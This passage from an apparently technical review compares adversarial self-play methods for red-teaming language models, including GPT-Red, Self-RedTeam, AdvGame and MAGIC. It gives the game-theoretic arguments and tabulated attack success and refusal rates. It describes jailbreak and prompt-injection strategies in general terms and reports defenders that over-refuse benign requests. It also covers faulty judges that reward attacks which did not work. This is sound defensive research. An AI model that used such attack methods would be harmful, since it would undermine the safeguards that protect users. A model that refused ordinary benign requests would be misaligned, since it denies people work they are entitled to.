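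The self-play attacks were also harder for the starting model to predict. Its perplexity on them was 24.7, compared with 8.6 for attacks from the other attacker, so predicting each token was roughly as hard as guessing among 25 equally likely options instead of 9. The adapting defender seems to have pushed the attacker towards prompts that the starting model would rarely write. Liu and colleagues report one drift penalty (0.01) and one sampling temperature (1.0) for their training, so neither explains the difference.

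An adapting defender wasn't enough by itself to make attacks diverse, however. Without the private reasoning, self-play produced the least diverse attacks, even less diverse than those from the attacker with a fixed opponent. Because the attacker and defender share weights, self-play changes both the attacker's opponent and how the attacker is trained.

Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with training only the defender on a fixed set of attacks. In the results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the first three columns show the share of adversarial prompts that drew a harmful answer, and the last shows the model's win rate against GPT-4o at following ordinary instructions.

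| Training | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | DAN | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 16.9% | 21.7% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 5.4% | 4.0% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, plus ordinary examples | 50.5% | 12.2% | 10.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, plus ordinary examples | 37.2% | 8.0% | 10.6% | 38.1% |

Self-play made the defender much safer than defender-only training on fixed attacks did, but both methods badly damaged its ability to follow instructions. Mixing ordinary examples into the training repaired the damage but reduced the safety gain. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks shared online, the gain over defender-only training disappeared. The largest remaining gain was on WildJailbreak, though the seed requests for training came from a different part of the same dataset. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than defender-only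 training, not counting the ordinary examples.

### Many different defenders

GPT-Red is by far the largest of these experiments. Wallace and colleagues trained it mainly on prompt injection, where an attacker uses low-authority text, such as a web page or a user's message, to try to override higher-authority instructions. They started it from GPT-5.5 and trained it against a set of OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. Defenders earned rewards for resisting its attacks and finishing their original task. Much of the evidence about the loop comes from smaller experiments, in which an internal model without safety training attacked a small GPT-5-series model.

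When Wallace and colleagues first tried self-play with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed to a narrow class of attacks. Adding many defenders, especially ones that were robust to different kinds of attack, encouraged the attacker to look for each model's particular weaknesses. Their main evidence is that many attacks failed to transfer among the nine frozen defenders. They don't report how often the collapse happened or how much variety the extra defenders restored.

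Facing different defenders can lead an attacker to vary its attacks without any added noise. In the two-by-two example, an attacker that can identify its defender and meets the two equally often uses both attacks equally often, though each choice is an exact best response. If it can't tell them apart and meets defender 1 in 60% of conversations, attack A succeeds 34% of the time and B 44%, so the best response is to send B every time. Extra defenders therefore add variety only if they have different weaknesses and the attacker can find out which one it is facing. The attacker would also return to using a single attack if it had a new one that worked 90% of the time on both defenders.

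This is variety between defenders. An attacker that tailors its attacks perfectly to each defender could still send that defender the same attack every time and miss the defender's other weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red's attempts were also very diverse within a single environment, but they base this on reading examples and give no measurement.

Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers without updating the defender. These attackers improved mainly against the defender they had trained on, did worse against others, and were more likely to collapse to a few strategies. They mention this without showing the data, but it agrees with what Liu and colleagues and Ma and colleagues found with much smaller models.

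The experiment compared defenders trained on attacks from a frozen attacker, a frozen attacker that could test its drafts on the defender, and an attacker that learned through self-play. Defenders trained on the self-play attacks became robust fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out direct injections. This supports training the attacker, but any of the three attackers could be close to or far from a smoothed best response, and the experiment didn't vary how close they were.

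In one experiment, a frozen attacker tried to make the defender break an instruction from a higher authority. The attacker did better by revising its drafts than by making the same number of independent attempts, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

Independent attempts are repeated draws from one mixed strategy, so a failure doesn't change what the attacker tries next. Suppose one of 100 candidate attacks works. Independent random draws need 100 attempts on average to find it. If every response let the attacker rule out half of the remaining candidates, seven attempts would be enough. Real responses are rarely that informative, but even a little information can help more than extra randomness. The experiment didn't test using responses and adding randomness together, and an attacker that revises its drafts might still benefit from trying a wider range of first drafts.

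GPT-Red's training seems to have helped most with failures that were hard to find. Wallace and colleagues gave it and an ordinary GPT-5.5 the same ten data-theft scenarios and the same tools, and ran each attacker three times. They plotted the number of successful attacks against the amount of text the attacker had generated, similar to a discovery curve. The two attackers progressed about equally on the easy scenarios, then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept succeeding. But the curve counts scenarios, so it doesn't show whether GPT-Red found ten different weaknesses or used one weakness ten times.

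### How robust did GPT-5.6 become?

OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6. The results were much better than for earlier models:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red searches for new attacks in the scenarios of a 2025 contest | Under 4% succeed |
| Attacks that people wrote for that contest | None succeed, after correcting one grading error |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Resists between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
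| One category of hard direct injections | Resists 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

Wallace and colleagues made the held-out tests deliberately hard. For one, they sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested the models without the additional safeguards used in deployed products.

People wrote the human attacks for older models and nobody revised them for GPT-5.6, which makes its perfect score against them less impressive. In the first test, GPT-Red did search for new attacks, but GPT-5.6 had learned from GPT-Red's earlier ones. If GPT-Red never considers some type of attack, that type is missing from both the training and the test. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find such attacks. GPT-5.1 also differs from GPT-5.6 in many other ways, so the rise from 5.2% to 95.9% doesn't measure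 GPT-Red's contribution alone.

### Fitting only the newest opponent

Keeping many opponents doesn't help much if the attacker trains against only one of them. This can happen in PSRO, where the equilibrium of the restricted game determines how often each opponent appears. In the bigger-number game, that equilibrium uses only the highest number found so far, so the older numbers have no effect on the next reply.

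In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) suspect that something similar happened in their experiments, which used games rather than red-teaming. In their version of PSRO, the best responses are programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the rules and the opponents' code, or a description of it, and wrote a program to beat those opponents. In some versions, it then revised the program after seeing its score. One game was rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 throws, where a good program has to spot patterns in its opponent's play.

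They tried two ways of choosing which opponents to show Gemini. Showing the five with the most weight in the equilibrium generally worked better than showing only those above a minimum weight. They suggest this is because the equilibrium often puts almost all its weight on the newest program, so under the minimum-weight rule Gemini sees only one opponent and writes a narrow reply that loses to others. They call this explanation plausible but don't test it directly.

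The researchers tested the final mixtures against 43 programs, most of them from past competitions. With no revision and no information about the opponents, Gemini's programs won by 135 throws on average, but their worst loss was by 614. With descriptions of the opponents, the average was about the same, at 130, but the worst loss fell to 67.

A stronger search for best responses did not always produce a better all-round player. The table compares simple revision with AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves many programs in parallel.

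| | Average win | Loss to worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Simple revision | 160 | 38 |
| AlphaEvolve | 51 | 25 |

The difference in worst losses is small compared with the variation between runs, while the difference in average wins is large. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak opponents drop out of the equilibrium, so the search concentrates on strong ones and gains little from exploiting the rest. In poker, though, AlphaEvolve did better on both measures. A red team looking for failures in many imperfect models might prefer the first program, even though the second is probably harder to exploit. The red team could also keep training the attacker against older defenders after they drop out of the equilibrium.

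### Varying the opponent or adding randomness?

*Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft paper from June 2026, includes a training loop and the closest thing to a direct test of smoothing. Its method, AdvGRPO, alternates between ten updates to the attacker and ten to the defender. The attacker has 7 or 14 billion parameters, and the defender has 7 billion. The attacker trains alone first because otherwise the defender wins too easily for either model to learn much.

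The loop made the defender considerably safer. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 85.9% of the time against the original model, 31.7% after training with the smaller attacker and 21.2% with the larger one. On DAN, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%, while the method of Paulus and colleagues reached 10.3%. *Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests that the attacks were too narrow to prepare the defender for unfamiliar jailbreaks. The attacker had narrowed to a few framings even though its defender kept changing, much as in Tava's runs. Its drift penalty of 0.1 was twenty times Tava's, but the two methods scale rewards differently, so the penalties aren't strictly comparable.

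To look for a remedy, the researchers trained three 14-billion-parameter attackers that differed only in how training controlled their entropy. The first had no entropy control. The second received a reward bonus for entropy in its first five tokens whenever its average entropy fell too low. The third used a method that rescales training updates to keep entropy steady. Each attacker trained for 200 steps against a fixed GPT-4.1, then wrote eight attacks for each test request.

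| | No control | Entropy bonus | Rescaled updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final entropy per token | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| ASR per attack | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Distance in meaning (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus gave the attacks more varied wording and slightly more varied meanings, but lowered their success rate by ten percentage points. The researchers read the attacks and found a wider range of settings but the same basic approach of placing the harmful request in a fictional or professional context. The bonus was also hard to tune, since raising its maximum strength from 0.1 to 0.15 made the attacker incoherent.

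This experiment does not quite test the logit response. In the ideal case, a constant bonus for the entropy of whole attacks would have produced a logit response, but this bonus covered only the opening words and switched on and off. Randomness in the opening words can also leave the method of attack unchanged, whereas independent noise on each type of attack would sometimes make the attacker switch types.

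Three comparisons put numbers on variety:

| Study | Change | Measure of variety | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Fixed defender to self-play | Effective number of tactics | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Tava | Frozen to adapting defender | Diversity retained after 24 updates | 52% | 55% |
| *Learning to Attack and Defend* | No control to entropy bonus | Distance in meaning | 0.30 | 0.34 |

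The largest measured gain comes from changing the opponent, and it is the only one of the three that clearly involves different tactics and not just different wording. The gap is smaller on similar measures, though. Self-play made attacks 17.8% more diverse in meaning and the entropy bonus made them about 13% more diverse, using different models and tasks. Tava's runs show that a single adapting defender may add almost nothing. Using several defenders with different weaknesses looks promising, but the evidence comes from Ma and colleagues' population, which had its own diversity bonus, and from GPT-Red, for which Wallace and colleagues published few figures.

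Choosing a defender at random can add noise to an attacker's payoffs, since it raises the success rates of some attacks and lowers others. Dudík and colleagues' method applies one random weighting of past opponents to an entire best response. But GPT-Red trained against many defenders in the same run, so the random draws largely averaged out, leaving it with an incentive to identify each defender.

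The fall from 83.9% to 73.4% doesn't show that randomness would make iterative red-teaming worse, because GPT-4.1 never changed and the most successful attack stayed successful throughout. If the defender patches the failures it encounters, a less successful but more varied attacker could still find more types of failure between patches, as in the model with ten failure types. None of these experiments counted distinct failure types under a fixed budget of attempts and patches.

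## Is red-teaming a language model really a zero-sum game?

Red-teaming a language model is only approximately a zero-sum game. If both sides train on a single safety score, one side's gain is the other's loss. But developers also want the defender to be useful, and some of the defender's mistakes don't benefit an attacker. The proof that smooth Fictitious Play (SFP), which Dziwoki and Horčík call Stochastic Fictitious Play, approaches equilibrium quickly requires the game to be zero-sum, but the bound on the attacker's regret holds without that assumption.

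### Where the proof needs the assumption

Dziwoki and Horčík bound each player's regret separately, and neither bound uses the opponent's payoffs. They need the zero-sum assumption only to cancel the attacker's total gain against the defender's total loss when they add the two bounds.

Now suppose the players have different payoffs. For any attack and defender, let the gap be the attacker's payoff minus the defender's loss. Adding the two regrets then gives

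exploitability ≤ (sum of the two regrets)/T + (average gap in the rounds played) − (average gap under random pairing),

where random pairing means matching past defenders with past attacks independently. In a zero-sum game the gap is always zero.

The extra terms can be large. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives an example based on rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs that imply each player loses 6 in a tie. Suppose that in every round one player plays paper and the other plays scissors, and they take turns winning. Each averages 0. Neither has any regret, because always playing rock would also have averaged 0, and always playing paper or scissors would have done worse. But if both drew independently from their own past moves, they would tie half the time and average −3. Each could then gain 3 by switching to rock, so exploitability is 6, and more rounds won't reduce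 it.

This pattern of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over pairs of moves in which neither player can gain by committing in advance to one fixed move. No-regret players always reach one. For two-player zero-sum games, *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows that if a coarse correlated equilibrium has error ε, the players' average strategies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. For other games, *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) notes that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

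Some departures from zero-sum are harmless. If the attacker earns a bonus that depends only on the attack, such as one for correct formatting, the average bonus is the same however we pair attacks with defenders, so the two gap terms cancel.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Even if real attackers have other aims, a developer has good reason to treat the game as zero-sum, because a defender that can withstand an opponent whose only aim is to make it fail can withstand any other attacker with the same options.

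Liu and colleagues prove that the defender in Self-RedTeam never gives an unsafe response at equilibrium. They assume that the judge scores an unsafe response −1, a safe response at least 0, and a refusal exactly 0, whatever the prompt. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker to lower it. Suppose that, at equilibrium, the defender answered some prompt unsafely. The attacker could hold the score to −1 by sending only that prompt, so the equilibrium score could be no higher than −1. But the defender could then raise the score to 0 by refusing everything, so it could not have been at equilibrium.

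The guarantee covers every prompt, including those nobody has tried, and it weakens gradually away from equilibrium. By the same argument, if exploitability is ε, no prompt has an expected score below −ε. The defender therefore fails with probability at most ε on a harmful request to which refusal is the best possible reply. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will get close to equilibrium.

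### A defender that refuses everything

The defender used in the proof may itself be at equilibrium. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker that sends only prompts for which no answer scores above 0. Refusing is then a best reply, and the attacker can't push a refusing defender below 0. An ideal defender, which refuses harmful requests and answers all others well, also scores 0 against this attacker, so the two defenders can't be distinguished by their training scores.

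*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for conversations in which the attacker splits a harmful request into parts that look harmless. If the payoff counts only harm, and refusing every request is always safe, then refusing every request is optimal.

Rewarding helpful answers isn't enough to stop the defender from refusing everything, because the attacker chooses the prompts and has no reason to send one that the defender can answer well. Training also has to include benign requests. Self-RedTeam includes them, and its attacker wins if the defender refuses a benign request. If the rewards for avoiding harm and for refusing correctly are both 1, the defender earns 2 for answering a benign request and 0 for refusing it, so refusing everything is no longer a best reply. The objection therefore applies to the theorem's idealised game but not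 to the game that Liu and colleagues trained on.

Another reply is to restrict the allowed defenders. Liu and colleagues suggest excluding any defender that refuses benign requests, which leaves the payoff zero-sum. They say the theorem then applies unchanged, but its proof compares the equilibrium defender with one that refuses everything, which the restriction excludes. The proof still works if some allowed defender is safe on every prompt. *Reflections and Fragments* instead looks for the most helpful defender among those that never fail, judging helpfulness by the worst case over benign requests.

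Over-refusal remains a problem in practice. The experiments in *Reflections and Fragments* trained attackers and defenders with separate added weights, then tested the defenders on WildJailbreak:

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Benign refusals before | Benign refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, 35B | 15.4% | 7.3% | 1.4% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 4, 26B | 42.1% | 36.2% | 0.1% | 10.6% |

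For Gemma, training prevented about six harmful answers per 100 attacks and added about ten wrongful refusals per 100 benign requests.

### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam uses the same weights to write attacks and to answer them. La Malfa and colleagues argue that this weakens the opposition between the roles. After a successful attack, training makes the model more likely to write that attack and less likely to give the harmful answer. Both updates change the same weights, so the one meant for the defender also alters the attacker. Paulus and colleagues add that a model which can write harmful attacks when prompted to is bound to be unsafe as a defender.

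This argument shows that the roles can interfere, but not how much. The model gets different instructions for each role, so in principle it can behave like two separate models. Liu and colleagues also scale the rewards separately for each role, which they found critical for learning both.

La Malfa and colleagues tested the effect by freezing Qwen 2.5 models and training a separate LoRA adapter for each role. The separately trained attackers were stronger than Self-RedTeam's. On 100 harmful requests to the original model, they succeeded 35% of the time at 3 billion parameters and 24% at 7 billion, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's attackers. Against Self-RedTeam's defenders, they succeeded 17% and 18% of the time, while Self-RedTeam's attackers had a 6% success rate against the separately trained defenders at both sizes.

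The defenders improved less consistently. These are the attack success rates on WildJailbreak:

| Model size | Original | Shared weights | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| 7B | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| 14B | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

At 7 billion parameters, a much stronger attacker did not produce a better defender on this test. The comparison also changes both whether the two roles share weights and how many weights are trained, because Self-RedTeam updates all of a model's weights while the adapters add at most a few per cent. A single adapter shared by both roles would have been a cleaner control. With separate adapters, the attacks were longer and more varied in wording, but about as similar to one another in meaning as Self-RedTeam's.

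### Attackers with their own aims

In a zero-sum game, the attacker earns whatever the defender loses, so it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is a bad response to any request. Paulus and colleagues argue that the attacker will then learn to confuse the defender instead of finding safety failures. Their method, AdvGame, uses separate models for the attacker and defender. It rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request, or when the defender deflects a benign one by giving safe, related information instead of an answer. It rewards the defender for deflecting harmful requests and complying with benign ones.

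This game is not zero-sum, but it may be close. If every response either complied or deflected, one side's gain would be roughly the other's loss. The main exception is gibberish, where the defender loses and the attacker gains nothing. If the defender loses 1 when a response is gibberish, then by the earlier formula, gibberish raises the bound on exploitability by at most the fraction of random pairings that produce it. For example, if 2% of those pairings produce gibberish, the bound rises by at most 0.02.

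AdvGame produced safer defenders than Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak. The table includes a version whose judge scores each response and one whose judge compares responses in pairs.

| | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame, scores | AdvGame, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B: attack success | 69.6% | 41.1% | 22.3% | 8.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B: benign requests answered | 100% | 98.4% | 93.6% | 94.4% |
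| Llama 3.1 8B: attack success | 58.6% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: benign requests answered | 98.8% | 72.8% | 45.6% | 69.9% |

The lowest attack success rate came from a defender that failed to answer more than half of the benign requests, so changing the attacker's reward did not prevent over-refusal. We also can't tell how much of the improvement came from abandoning the zero-sum reward. Even the version with scores uses separate models, unlike Self-RedTeam, and the main ablations compare judges, sampling methods, and fixed and trained attackers.

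AdvGame's advantage was largest against readable attacks. Against PAIR, in which a language model rewrites its prompt after each attempt, Qwen's failure rate was 7.2% with AdvGame and 37.2% with Self-RedTeam. Against a method that produces unreadable strings, the rates were 25.3% with AdvGame and 23.4% with Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues used a drift penalty to keep their attacker close to readable text.

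### Replying after seeing the prompt

An ordinary Nash equilibrium allows the defender to answer badly on prompts the attacker never sends. Suppose the defender's equilibrium score is 0, and on one prompt the attacker never sends, a careful answer would score 1 and a dangerous one −1. A defender that gives each answer half the time would average 0 on that prompt. The attacker would gain nothing by sending it, so the pair can still be at equilibrium.

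MAGIC uses subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give a best reply to every possible prompt. If every prompt has a safe fallback, the defender then never responds unsafely. Self-RedTeam's theorem guarantees only that the expected score on each prompt is at least 0, which is weaker when a safe answer can score above 0.

This doesn't make the game less zero-sum, because the attacker's reward in MAGIC is the negative of the defender's, plus a formatting bonus that depends only on the attack. But it may leave SFP with nothing to speed up. A defender that could choose the best reply to each prompt separately would be best against every attacker, so play would not cycle, and a single exact best response would solve the defender's side.

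Real defenders fall short of this because a patch for one kind of prompt can weaken the response to another. The same prompt can also come from someone with a harmful or benign aim, as in the conversations that *Reflections and Fragments* studies. The best reply then depends on how often each kind of person sends it, so the attacker's mix matters again.

MAGIC's training only approximates its equilibrium, because the defender practises on the prompts that the current attacker writes. It still cut attack success on WildGuardTest from 36.5% to 2.3% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, compared with 25.5% for Self-RedTeam. An ablation on the same model shows what the moving attacker contributed:

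| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Benign requests answered, WildJailbreak | Benign requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| No attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Both sides train | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

Training both sides gave the best balance between safety and helpfulness but not the lowest attack success rate. The balance was worse at 14 billion parameters, where the share of benign XSTest requests answered fell from 93.6% to 88.8%. The defender was still far from responding safely to every prompt. In a multi-turn test, at least one of ten attack strategies succeeded for 85.4% of harmful requests, down from 94.9% before training.

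### When the judge is wrong

If the attacker and developer train on the same faulty judge, the game is still exactly zero-sum, but the payoffs are wrong. The attacker is rewarded for attacks that are not failures, and the developer makes unnecessary patches to stop them.

Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, examined this in a system that attacks the safeguards of a financial-services application. The judge, Opus 4.8, had to decide whether each response broke the policy under attack. The researchers picked out 274 attacks that the judge had counted as successes but whose explanations suggested that the response had done something else wrong. One of the researchers checked all 274 by hand and found that none had achieved its objective.

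These cases don't show how common such errors are, because the researchers chose them for looking suspicious, and only one person reviewed them. The study also didn't test how the errors affect training. But it shows why agreement with an existing judge is a poor measure of accuracy. Opus accepted all 274 false successes, so a judge that always agreed with Opus would have accepted them too. A second judge, Jev, agreed with Opus on only 80.3% of ordinary cases but rejected 223 of the false successes.

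Adding noise to payoffs doesn't correct this kind of error, because fresh noise averages out over many rounds while the judge's error stays the same. Suppose one attack works 40% of the time, and another never works but gets a score of 0.9 from the judge. With Gumbel noise of scale 0.1, the attacker chooses the working attack 0.7% of the time. At a scale of 0.5, this rises to 27%, and no amount of noise can raise it above half.

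If every average score is within 0.05 of the true value, the judge adds at most 0.1 to true exploitability. An attack that never works but is scored at 0.9 is far outside that limit. Errors in the other direction may be more dangerous. If the judge scores a harmful response as safe, the attacker isn't rewarded for finding it, and the response also counts as safe under Self-RedTeam's theorem. A red team can reduce both kinds of error by having people check samples of the attacks the judge scored as successes and as failures. More rounds of SFP can't replace these checks.

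### What perturbation still offers

The attacker's regret bound holds whatever the defender is trying to achieve, including being helpful, and even if the defender isn't learning at all. With 1,000 listed attacks and 3,270 rounds, SFP keeps the attacker's average success rate within 0.05 of the rate for the best single attack in hindsight, with probability at least 3/4.

The bound gives the developer a guarantee even when the game isn't zero-sum. Suppose the attacker's average success rate over the run was 12%. If the bound held, no attack on the list would succeed more than 17% of the time against a defender drawn at random from those in the run. The guarantee still requires a list of attacks, and it applies to a randomly drawn defender, so the last defender could do worse.

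Faster methods also exist for games whose payoffs don't sum to zero. *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* (2021) proves that each player's total regret in these games can grow as slowly as a power of log T, even with many players. Average play then approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium much faster than the √T regret bound for SFP implies.

Noise also widens the search even if the game is not zero-sum. In the earlier example with three attacks, the perturbed attacker tried attack C because its success rate was close enough to the others', and this choice did not depend on the defender's payoffs.

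The developer loses any assurance that 17% is close to the best achievable. In a zero-sum game, the defender's regret bound provides this assurance by limiting how far the attacker's success rate can stay above the value of the game. With separate payoffs, low regret means only that no single fixed defender would have earned a much higher reward, and that reward could include credit for answering benign requests as well as resisting attacks. The usual stopping test also no longer works, so the red team would have to measure separately how much each player could gain by switching strategies.
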